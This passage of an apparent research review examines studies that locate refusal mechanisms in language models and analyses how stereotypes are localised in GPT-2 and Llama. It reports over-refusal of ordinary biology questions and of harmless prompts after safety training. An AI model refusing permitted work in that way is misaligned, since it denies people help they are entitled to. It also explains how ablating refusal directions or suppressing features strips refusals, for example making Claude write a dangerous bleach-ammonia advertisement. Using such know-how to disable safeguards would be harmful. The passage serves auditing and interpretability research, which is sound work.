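In Gemma 2 2B, altering all the selected bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count, even though Gemma's trigger had closed the largest share of the internal gap of the three models. Other components may have compensated for the altered heads. Or the model may have been so close to certain refusal that it still refused after a large fall in the score. For example, a model whose refusal log-odds fall from 10 to 4 still refuses 98% of the time.

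Frank also checked whether an internal measure could predict which answers would change. Across 96 altered answers, the change in activation along a direction separating sensitive from ordinary prompts correlated with refusal at 0.43. After removing the average differences between the interventions, the correlation was −0.09 (interval −0.38 to 0.22). The first correlation therefore mostly reflects that some interventions had larger effects than others on both measures. The second is a weak test because nearly all the answers came out the same way under three of the five interventions, but it gives an auditor no reason to rely on the internal measure instead of reading the answers.

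The circuits that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found predicted written refusals much better. Their score was the probability of beginning a refusal, which is close to the behaviour itself. Frank's scores were the likelihood of a different answer and the contributions of individual heads, and many other parts of the model can affect whether those lead to a written refusal.

Counts of written refusals can also be wrong. In separate steering experiments, Frank used three language models to label the answers, then had people check a sample. Correcting for the labeling errors raised Phi's estimated refusal rate from 57.9% to 69.7%. An error of 12 points would not hide the effect of the ten heads, but it could hide a modest effect or make one appear where there is none.

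### Feature graphs in a production model

Open models with a few billion parameters may not refuse in the same way as a commercial assistant. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the smaller of the models the AI company Anthropic offered to customers. They work at Anthropic and had access to the model's weights and activations.

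The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention weights and added error terms to correct the imitation's inaccuracies. This let them calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and draw the result as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the imitation, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

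Their main example of refusal is a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because the mixture produces a toxic gas, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word. Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" led to features for the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia. These led to features for harmful requests in general, then to features for refusing, and finally to features that make "I" more likely. The refusal features also suppressed features for warning the user.

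The researchers suppressed one group of features at a time:

- Without the features for the danger of the mixture, the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning.
- Without the features for harmful requests, it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.
- Without the features that mark the text as a conversation between a person and an assistant, it gave an immediate warning instead of its usual refusal.

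The second result is the most useful for an audit. The model still had information that the mixture is dangerous but no longer refused in its usual way. This fits the separation between detecting harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues found in other models. However, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, a stronger change than zeroing them that may put the model in states no prompt produces.

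To see whether the pattern held more generally, Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features had a consistent influence when the model refused. They fell into several loose groups by meaning, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single switch between harmful and harmless. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, fed into features for harmful requests in general.

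Features for particular harms were mostly active in ordinary text, while those for harmful requests were mostly active in conversations with an assistant. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm during initial training, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general response. This is plausible, but they studied the finished model, so they did not observe the connections forming.

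The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal and covers every behaviour in the paper, including arithmetic and poetry, so the rate for refusal could be higher or lower. The published examples are successes that the researchers selected. Because the graphs leave out inactive features, they are especially poor at explaining why a model did not refuse, which an auditor would often want to know.

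### Comparing the three studies

In all three studies, refusal passes through intermediate stages. In Claude, features for specific dangers lead to features for harmful requests and then to features for refusing. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that separates sensitive from ordinary questions forms at layers 15 and 16, just before the candidate trigger at layer 17 and the heads that depend on it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, restoring the signal at layer 15 is enough to bring back most of a lost refusal. None of the studies found a single head, edge or feature that accounts for refusal by itself. This is consistent with the finding that different neuron rows can produce refusal.

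The findings seem to differ on whether refusal has one dimension or several. Restoring a single number recovered 94.2% of the refusal log-odds in Qwen, while the features in Claude formed several groups. Both could be true of the same model if many features feed one signal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the directions in earlier work may represent harm in general rather than refusal. The direction in Qwen comes from subtracting harmless requests from harmful ones, so it could well mix harm and refusal.

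It's difficult to go further because the studies differ in almost everything that determines what a circuit contains.

| Study | Unit | Comparison | Main internal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Edges between attention and MLP outputs | The same harmful request with and without the refusal direction | Refusal signal at layer 15, refusal log-odds |
| Frank | Attention heads | A sensitive request and a matched ordinary one | Likelihood of the ordinary request's answer |
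| Lindsey and colleagues | Features that stand in for MLP blocks | None, since each graph describes one prompt | Contribution to the word "I" |

The difference in units matters because Lindsey and colleagues copied the attention weights from the original model and did not try to explain them. If a head in Claude triggers refusal by attending to a dangerous word, their graph would leave that step unexplained. The absence of such a head from their account is therefore not evidence against Frank's.

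The studies come closest to overlapping on Qwen2.5 7B, one of Frank's nine further models. Frank selected a head in layer 25 of this model, but Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a signal at layer 15 that controls refusal. A later head can't start that signal, so Frank's head is probably not the trigger for the refusals they studied, though it may matter for something else because the prompts differed. Running both methods on the same prompts in this model would show whether any of Frank's candidates lie on the 699 edges.

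## Whether one refusal finding covers other kinds of refusal

Chat models also refuse harmless requests, for example because they don't know the answer, lack an ability such as hearing audio, or won't reveal their own instructions. The 699 edges that rebuild the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were found using harmful requests, and they may play no part when the same model says it has never heard of a book. Most of the evidence on other kinds of refusal concerns directions and autoencoder features, so it gives little indication of whether the same edges are involved.

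### Eleven categories of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly answer, because they treat it as a person, need an ability it lacks, leave out essential information or have no definite answer. The last category comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. For each category, the researchers found a refusal direction in the usual way, from 32 prompts that a model should refuse and 32 harmless ones.

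They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, 0.40 between crime and incomplete requests, and 0.13 between a general safety category and incomplete requests. Directions built from different prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or higher, so the small samples don't explain these differences.

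To study over-refusal, Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the direction for harmful requests. They conclude that the usual refusal direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, not refusal in general.

They then added each direction to the activations while the model answered 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. By design, the unmodified model refused half of each. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both groups, and the researchers describe the directions as a single control knob. But when a model refuses almost everything, the directions' effects can't differ much. At a lower strength, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 38% for three of the non-safety directions to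 82% for professional advice. The paper doesn't explain why 38% is below the unmodified model's 50%. In Qwen 7B Chat, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate even at full strength.

Removing a direction separates the categories better. The table shows what share of refusals stopped when the researchers removed one direction built from safety prompts.

| Model | Safety and policy refusals | Other refusals |
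|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 92.4% | 75.7% |

Most of the other refusals stopped in Qwen but continued in Gemma, so in Gemma they must depend partly on something else. The Llama figures are less certain because the paper is inconsistent about whether Llama itself had refused all the test prompts beforehand.

These results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Another direction from the same collection of safety prompts stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The main text reports, as evidence of a shared core, that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. According to the appendix, this figure is the best of five draws under a different way of selecting prompts, and the plain mixture averaged 45.8%.

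The evidence from autoencoder features has a similar problem. For each of 11 categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features that were most often active on refused prompts and least often active on answered ones. They report that 893 features in one layer appeared in all 11 lists, but their table of pairwise overlaps shows two lists sharing only 767, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even 767 would be a large overlap, but ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts. The researchers also used only ten features for steering, far fewer than the 1,000 in each list, so many of the shared features may have little to do with refusal.

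The directions did affect how the models explained their refusals. One direction was for requests that treat the model as a person. When steered with it in a test of 25 harmful prompts, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. In one steered answer about stealing money, it explained that a text-based AI has no body. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

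To check that the directions didn't just reflect subject matter, the researchers rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities but kept their topics. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals citing limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites did not have this effect. The remaining three raised the number of safety explanations from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance.

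### Knowledge-based and safety-based refusal

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set on one topic. One prompt might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two prompts are near copies of these that the model should answer. The researchers kept a set only if all six models refused and answered as intended. Three of the models were standard versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the other three had extra refusal training.

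Subtracting the answerable prompts gave one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. Their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one, but this is the same result in another form. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, the projection of each onto the direction halfway between them is

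projection = √((1 + c) / 2)

For c = 0.75, this gives about 0.94. Two perpendicular directions would still give 0.71, so a projection above 0.9 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell refused prompts from answered ones using the model's activations. Classifiers trained on safety prompts were right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge prompts, whereas those trained on knowledge prompts were right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety prompts. Guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety-based refusal relies more on the shared signal. Alternatively, the knowledge classifiers may have learned to recognise invented names, which would not help with prompts about real people.

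A finding about safety-based refusal may therefore be more likely to carry over to knowledge-based refusal than the reverse. But the classifiers only show what information the activations contain. Son and colleagues tested written refusals by adding directions but not by removing them, so their test can't show whether knowledge-based refusals depend on the safety direction.

The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the last few layers. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds favoured "legal" and "privacy" on the safety side and "presently" on the knowledge side. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This would explain why Joad and colleagues could change the reason for a refusal without making the model comply.

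### Refusals about the model itself

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your exact system prompt?" They used ten prompts of each kind to find a direction for that kind in Gemma 2 9B. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

They next disabled the 250 autoencoder features most strongly linked to each category. Disabling the features for harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of self-reference questions at 100%. Disabling the self-reference features lowered refusal of self-reference questions from 100% to 35% but left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Disabling random features had no such effect.

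The first measure, which suggested two separate mechanisms, only searched answers for refusal phrases. A language model acting as judge classified most of the lost self-reference refusals as deflections, in which the tested model changed the subject without formally declining. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the self-reference features had an effect of 0.20 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55), compared with 0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) for the harmful-content features. The evidence that the self-reference features control disclosure is therefore weak, although they do affect the wording.

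Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-content direction to self-reference questions. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The counted phrases include "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

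The reverse experiment raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The researchers describe this effect as an order of magnitude smaller than the other experiment's, but the increase was about a third as large (2.54 versus 7.82). The two phrase lists also differ in length, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### One mechanism or several

These studies seem to disagree about whether refusal has one mechanism or several. They all include Gemma 2 9B, so model differences can't explain why the directions look much more similar in one study than in the others. The prompts are a more likely explanation. Khindkar and Povarova compared requests about nerve gas with questions about the speed of light, so their directions also reflect subject matter. Son and colleagues matched the subject and wording, and found a similarity of 0.71 in the same model.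 They also chose the layer with the highest similarity, which would raise the figure somewhat.

The choice of intervention explains much of the remaining conflict. Suppose a model has separate mechanisms for harmful requests and for questions it can't answer, and both feed the components that write "I'm sorry". Adding either signal would produce a refusal, which would suggest a single mechanism, but removing one would stop only its own kind of refusal, which would suggest two. Both results would be correct, because the mechanisms share only their last steps. This account fits Gemma well but Qwen less well, because removing a safety direction from Qwen also stopped three quarters of the other refusals. The models themselves therefore probably differ too.

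None of the three studies has a category for political refusals. The closest evidence is the candidate trigger that Frank found using political questions, most of which the model didn't refuse.

### Biology, and whether a refusal matches the model's internal features

A model may refuse a dangerous biology question because it recognises the danger, or because it refuses most questions about biology. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested five small models on 75 prompts in three groups: ordinary biology, research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and topics close to a biological hazard. Llama 3.2 1B refused 30% of the ordinary prompts and 91% of the hazard prompts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini refused 95% of the hazard prompts, but also 83% and 87% of the ordinary ones.

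DeLeeuw also tried to measure whether a refusal matches what happens inside the model, using a divergence score:

D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here s describes the answer using five labels, such as "refuse", "comply" and "hedge". The vector f describes how active five groups of autoencoder features were, including groups for hazard vocabulary and for refusal. The matrix T converts the labels into the feature pattern expected for that answer. D is 0 when the actual and expected patterns match and rises as they diverge. A refusal with a high D might be shallow, because hazard features stay active while the model declines.

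In Gemma 4 E2B, the D values of refused and answered prompts were 0.647 apart and didn't overlap. DeLeeuw calls this gap real structure in the activations, but the formula for D could produce it from the labels alone. Suppose the expected pattern is (1, 0) for a refusal and (0, 1) for an answer, and the model's features are (0.8, 0.6) on every prompt. D is then 0.2 for every refusal and 0.4 for every answer. To test the score, an auditor would need to compare prompts with the same label.

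In Gemma 2 2B, D was higher on hazard prompts than on ordinary ones. But the model hedged on all 22 hazard prompts and refused none of the 75 prompts, so the result can't show how deep its refusals are. DeLeeuw had also fitted T to the same data. When he refitted T on prompts with different framing, ordinary prompts had the higher scores.

DeLeeuw also doubts the features. He selected them by statistics rather than meaning, and many responded to general technical and governance vocabulary. In a separate set of 100 ordinary biology prompts, "refusal" features were active on 82 that the model answered. He suggests they may detect biology rather than hazard.

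DeLeeuw's legality control tests whether models refuse a request because its subject is dangerous or because it is illegal. The control uses psilocybin, which is tightly controlled in the United States. However, DeLeeuw describes the drug as biologically non-toxic, and regulators have given it a special status as a possible treatment for depression.

| Model | Hazard prompts refused | Psilocybin cultivation refused | Psilocybin pharmacology refused |
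|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B, answers up to 80 tokens | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, answers up to 150 tokens | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Only Gemma refused psilocybin questions more often than hazardous biology questions. Legal status can't fully explain this, because a further comparison found no refusals about growing cannabis, which is in the same legal category. The psilocybin percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests as few as four prompts per cell, in which case a single answer could move a result by 25 points. DeLeeuw built the audit over a weekend and calls its evidence preliminary. The psilocybin control is still worth copying with more prompts, because without it an auditor could mistake a response to illegality for a response to danger.

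### Editing one category at a time

If each category of refusal had its own circuit, an engineer could strengthen refusal in one category without affecting the others. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used EAP-IG to find a set of MLP channels for each of five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They then trained the model to refuse harmful prompts in one category, changing only the weights of that category's channels.

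In Llama 3.1 8B, the crime edit raised refusal of harmful crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. A similar edit that could change any MLP output channel reached 86.0% but also made the model refuse 15.4% of harmless prompts. In this case, limiting the edit to the selected channels helped the model keep answering harmless prompts.

That is a different kind of selectivity from separating crime from hate. The crime edit also raised refusal on two benchmarks that are not limited to crime, from 32.0% to 83.8% on WildJailbreak and from 75.0% to 95.2% on SORRY-Bench. Kasliwal and colleagues report that the selected channels overlap substantially across categories. These results suggest that refusals of different harms share much of the same circuitry.

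The edits had more difficulty producing refusals for health and legal advice. Across the six models, they brought refusal of harmful prompts to between 14.2% and 66.4% for health and between 26.0% and 65.0% for legal, compared with as much as 92.8% for hate. Refusing advice may depend on other components. The lower rates may also arise because the researchers limited the strength of each edit to keep over-refusal low, or because acceptable and unacceptable requests for advice are harder to tell apart. Since the edit trains the model to refuse, its success shows that the chosen channels can produce refusal, but not that the original model used them to refuse.

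### The effect of training order

The same training data can produce very different refusal behaviour. Son and colleagues trained each of their three models on knowledge-based and safety-based refusal in both orders. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.4% | 62.9% |
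| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 61.8% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 46.6% |
| Both mixed together | 16.0% | 55.4% |

Qwen and Gemma also refused far more harmless prompts when safety training came first. Classifiers trained on safety prompts still transferred better than those trained on knowledge prompts in both orders, so this internal pattern persisted despite the change in behaviour. The researchers did not search for circuits in the differently trained models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same heads or edges produced the refusals.

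### Refusal in other languages

A circuit found in English may exist in another language but fail to activate. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on matched harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages. Refusal weakened in languages with less training data, most sharply between the better-resourced and less-resourced halves of the list. The paper cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that one refusal direction works across languages, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English.

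Ifebi and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect harm from the models' activations. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the classifiers ranked the harmful one higher at least 85% of the time in all but the least-resourced group of languages. Yet the models often didn't refuse those harmful prompts. The researchers suggest that the harm signal is present but too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In a few of the least-resourced languages, the harm signal nearly disappeared in later layers.

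This fits the separation between detecting harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues found in English. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, and Ifebi and colleagues took the refusal direction from English prompts. They also counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a safety failure, even if the model had misunderstood a machine-translated request. Even so, an English audit can't establish how a model refuses in Yoruba.

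### Which refusals to sample

An auditor should call something "the refusal circuit" only if it passes the same tests on every kind of refusal the model produces. The auditor can search for the circuit using plainly harmful requests, then measure F, N and written refusals separately for each category below.

| Refusals to sample | Matched prompts that the model answers |
|---|---|
| At least two unlike harms, such as crime and hate | Harmless requests on the same subject |
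| Medical or legal advice | General information on the same subject |
| Questions whose answers the model can't know | The same question about something well documented |
| Requests beyond its abilities or missing information | The same request in a form it can handle |
| Questions about its own instructions | General questions about language models |
| Political topics | The same question about a less sensitive event |
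| Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology with similar vocabulary |
| Harmless requests it wrongly refuses | Similar harmless requests |
| Harmful requests in each language its users speak | Harmless requests in that language |

If the model never refuses in one of these categories, the auditor should report that and leave the category out of the claim. If the circuit fails in a category, the auditor should give it a narrower name, such as "a circuit for refusing harmful requests in English".

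Ten prompts per category are too few, because even if ablating a circuit stopped all ten refusals, the true share it stops could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it stopped all 60 refusals in a sample of 60 prompts, the true share would be at least 95%, at the same confidence level.

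## Locating stereotypes in sentence completion

To find the source of a stereotype, researchers usually give a model an unfinished sentence and score the next word. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a statistical method that separates direct from indirect effects. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly, but it may also have an indirect effect by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. In their study, the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head instead of the aspirin.

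They combined 17 sentence openings with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". Their score is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

y = P(he) / P(she)

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find how much of it passes through one component, the researchers measured two further effects:

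- For the direct effect, the sentence contains "man" but the component keeps its value from "nurse".
- For the indirect effect, the sentence contains "nurse" but the component takes its value from "man".

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. If patching one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1.

### What the GPT-2 study located

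In GPT-2 Small, patching 4% of the neurons had the same effect as patching all of them, and 57% of these neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer. These results are less surprising given that the researchers patched neurons only at the position of the profession, where patching all of them amounts to replacing "nurse" with "man". The results therefore partly show where the model represents the word itself and the factual gender of "man".

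When Vig and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, the effects summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for patching them all together. They conclude that the neurons reinforce one another, but some of the difference may come from measuring each effect as a proportional change in a ratio. If each of ten neurons doubles the ratio on its own, each has an effect of 1, and the separate effects add up to 10. Patching all ten together multiplies the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023, even though each neuron adds the same amount to the logit difference as it does alone.

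Testing neurons one at a time can make a stereotype look impossible to locate. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), removing single neurons from GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 lowered the likelihood of stereotyped completions by at most 0.03%, but removing groups of influential neurons improved a score that combines bias with language ability.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotyped continuation is "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, and the other is "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched only the attention weights. Ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had the same effect as all 144 together, and the six strongest were in layers 4 and 5. This does not mean the other 134 heads were inactive, since many of them reduced the effect.

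The researchers also kept only 87 of the 160 sentences, dropping those where the model showed little or no bias in the expected direction. This makes sense when looking for the source of a bias, but it raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing text, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations and spread out under another.

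*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) re-examined the 144 heads with three search methods. As the paper explains, heads are worth studying because only attention can bring gender information to the position where the model predicts the pronoun, unless the last word of the prompt already carries that information.

### Nationalities, professions and a one-sided score

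Chandna and colleagues extended the search to edges, which they ranked with EAP in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. They put 224 nationalities and 320 professions into two sentences each:

- "Afghan people are so"
- "As expected, Afghan people are so"
- "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded"
- "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised"

The researchers took the model's ten most probable next words for each prompt. They used a sentiment classifier to label whether each word made a nationality sentence positive or negative, and a word list to sort the words after the profession prompts into male, female and neutral. They then divided the nationality prompts by whether positive or negative words had more probability, and the profession prompts by whether male or female words did.

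| Model | Nationalities, positive / negative | With "As expected", positive / negative | Professions with "scolded", male / female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92 / 132 | 141 / 83 | 293 / 27 |
| GPT-2 Large | 139 / 85 | 69 / 155 | 290 / 30 |
| Llama 2 | 216 / 8 | 216 / 8 | 298 / 22 |

Adding "As expected" moved at least 49 nationalities from negative to positive in GPT-2 Small and at least 70 from positive to negative in GPT-2 Large. The labels in these two models are therefore weak evidence of how the model generally treats a nationality.

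Chandna and colleagues tried two scores and two replacements, and chose the one-sided sum and the real words "Emirati" and "broadcaster". For a nationality with a positive lean, the one-sided sum is the total probability of the positive words, so it doesn't compare that nationality with any other. A model that completed all 224 sentences with "friendly" would get a very high score while treating every nationality alike. Llama 2 may do something close to this, since it leans positive on 216 nationalities. Replacing the nationality with "Emirati" does add a comparison to the ranking, but the edges may still be part of whatever makes the model choose a pleasant adjective after "so".

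They chose the one-sided sum because the selected edges usually came closer to the full model on it than on the two-sided score. This isn't true in Llama 2 for professions with a male lean, where the reported gaps between the selected edges and the full model are 1.3336 and 1.0586 on the one-sided sum, but 1.0876 and 0.9545 on the two-sided score. Two sums of probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the calculation of the one-sided gaps must differ from the published definition.

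### What the 40% is a share of

Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias is localised, meaning concentrated in a small part of the network. One of their two kinds of evidence is that the highest-ranked edges lie in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, mainly in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama 2. However, the Llama 2 result covers 14 of the model's 32 layers, which is not a small part of the network.

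Removing "40% of the top edges" lowered the score by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, while a similar drop in GPT-2 Large required removing 60%. The paper never states what total the edge percentages refer to, and the possible readings differ enormously.

| Share of | GPT-2 Small (40%) | GPT-2 Large (60%) | Llama 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edges in the model | 12,996 of 32,491 | 486,422 of 810,703 | 637,152 of 1,592,881 |
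| The top edges in their side-effect test | 160 of 400 | 600 of 1,000 | 1,200 of 3,000 |

The 40% almost certainly means 40% of all the edges in the model rather than 40% of the top 400, unless the side-effect test and the ablation graph measured bias in different ways. In the side-effect test, corrupting all 400 of the top edges in GPT-2 Small lowered measured bias by at most 35.88%. If 160 of those edges had been enough to remove over 90% of the bias, corrupting all 400 should have removed far more than a third. The same result rules out a third reading, that the percentages refer to the ten edges the researchers describe removing in an appendix. The graph's caption also supports the whole-model reading, since it describes the percentage as edges ablated "from" each model.

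On that reading, the result doesn't support localisation. Removing 13,000 of 32,491 edges would probably disrupt most of what GPT-2 Small does, and the researchers did not remove random edges for comparison. Some of the highest-ranked edges also look general. In GPT-2 Small, the top edge for both positive and negative nationalities runs from the last MLP block to the output, a connection that could affect almost any next-word prediction.

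### Edges that change with the prompt and with training

Chandna and colleagues next compared the lists of top edges. Within one kind of prompt, the edges for positive and negative nationalities overlapped heavily, as did those for male and female professions, but nationalities and professions had almost no edges in common. Chandna and colleagues infer that the model represents different biases separately, but the prompts also call for different kinds of word. "People are so" needs an adjective, while "everyone scolded" is likely to be followed by a pronoun such as "him". An unbiased task that needs an adjective and one that needs a pronoun might share just as few edges.

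"Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" mean nearly the same thing, yet their top edges barely overlapped. The sentences about a mistake and a miracle overlapped substantially in their edges despite having different meanings. The nationality result isn't a clean test of wording in the GPT-2 models, because adding "As expected" also changed which nationalities went into the positive and negative sets. Even so, an auditor who found edges with one of the nationality sentences couldn't assume that they applied to the other.

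Chandna and colleagues also trained copies of each model on text that described every nationality positively, and other copies on the works of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with the prompts. Both kinds of training noticeably changed the list of top edges, although the researchers say that the Shakespeare training left the bias itself unchanged. A model's edge list may therefore be out of date after an unrelated update.

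### Side effects of corrupting bias edges

To reduce bias without retraining, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top edges with those from a corrupted copy of the input. They did this for 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2. They then measured the models' performance on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and CoNLL-2003, a test of recognising names of people, places and organisations.

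| Model | Prompts used to find the edges | Measured bias | CoLA | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality | −35.88% | −22.60% | −20.40% |
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality, "As expected" | −30.37% | −18.13% | −12.63% |
| GPT-2 Small | Profession, "scolded" | −21.85% | −0.66% | −2.70% |
| GPT-2 Small | Profession, "praised" | −19.86% | −2.55% | −2.83% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality | +8.89% | −3.09% | −6.03% |
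| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, "As expected" | −71.30% | −4.67% | −3.37% |
| GPT-2 Large | Profession, "scolded" | −2.87% | −6.43% | −0.18% |
| GPT-2 Large | Profession, "praised" | −1.15% | −10.00% | −1.23% |
| Llama 2 | Nationality | −9.16% | −2.10% | −0.01% |
| Llama 2 | Nationality, "As expected" | −35.40% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama 2 | Profession, "scolded" | −28.84% | −5.70% | −6.28% |
| Llama 2 | Profession, "praised" | −25.00% | −7.08% | −3.90% |

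The table as a whole doesn't fit the fundamental trade-off that Chandna and colleagues describe between reducing bias and keeping general ability, though its first row does. In GPT-2 Large, intervening on the "praised" edges had almost no effect on bias but still lowered CoLA performance by 10%. In Llama 2, intervening on the "As expected" edges lowered measured bias by over a third with practically no side effects. The intervention is also unpredictable. In GPT-2 Large, it raised bias by 8.89% on one nationality prompt and lowered it by 71.30% on the other.

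A lower bias score is not necessarily an improvement. Nearly all nationalities counted as positive in Llama 2, so a 35.40% fall in the score probably means the model became less likely to generate something pleasant about most of them.

In the test of side effects, the corrupted copy for the grammar task was the test sentence with every noun replaced by "XYZ". For entity recognition, it seems to have been the sentence with two random words swapped, though the description names the grammar task both times. In both cases, the intervention gives the model damaged information about the sentence it is being tested on. Intervening on random edges might have done as much harm, so the drops in performance don't establish any special link between bias and grammar.

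### Bias between "us" and "them"

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with random edges. They studied whether the same three models and Llama 3 8B write more favourably about "us" than about "them". They put 165 identities into four templates, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", to make 660 prompts, and compared these with versions that use "they". They scored the next word with a list that rates words for happiness from 1 to 9, counting words above 6 as positive and below 4 as negative.

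They used the same test as Chandna and colleagues to choose between the same two scores but reached the opposite answer, preferring the difference between positive and negative words. They also preferred a nonsense word as the replacement. Their figures show why the test is a poor guide. On the "we" prompts in GPT-2 Small, the top 30 edges missed 0.168 of a difference score of 0.277, and 0.192 of a one-sided score of 0.392. The first gap is smaller in absolute terms but larger as a share of its score (61% versus 49%). Measured as a share, the one-sided score did better in six of the eight comparisons that used the nonsense word.

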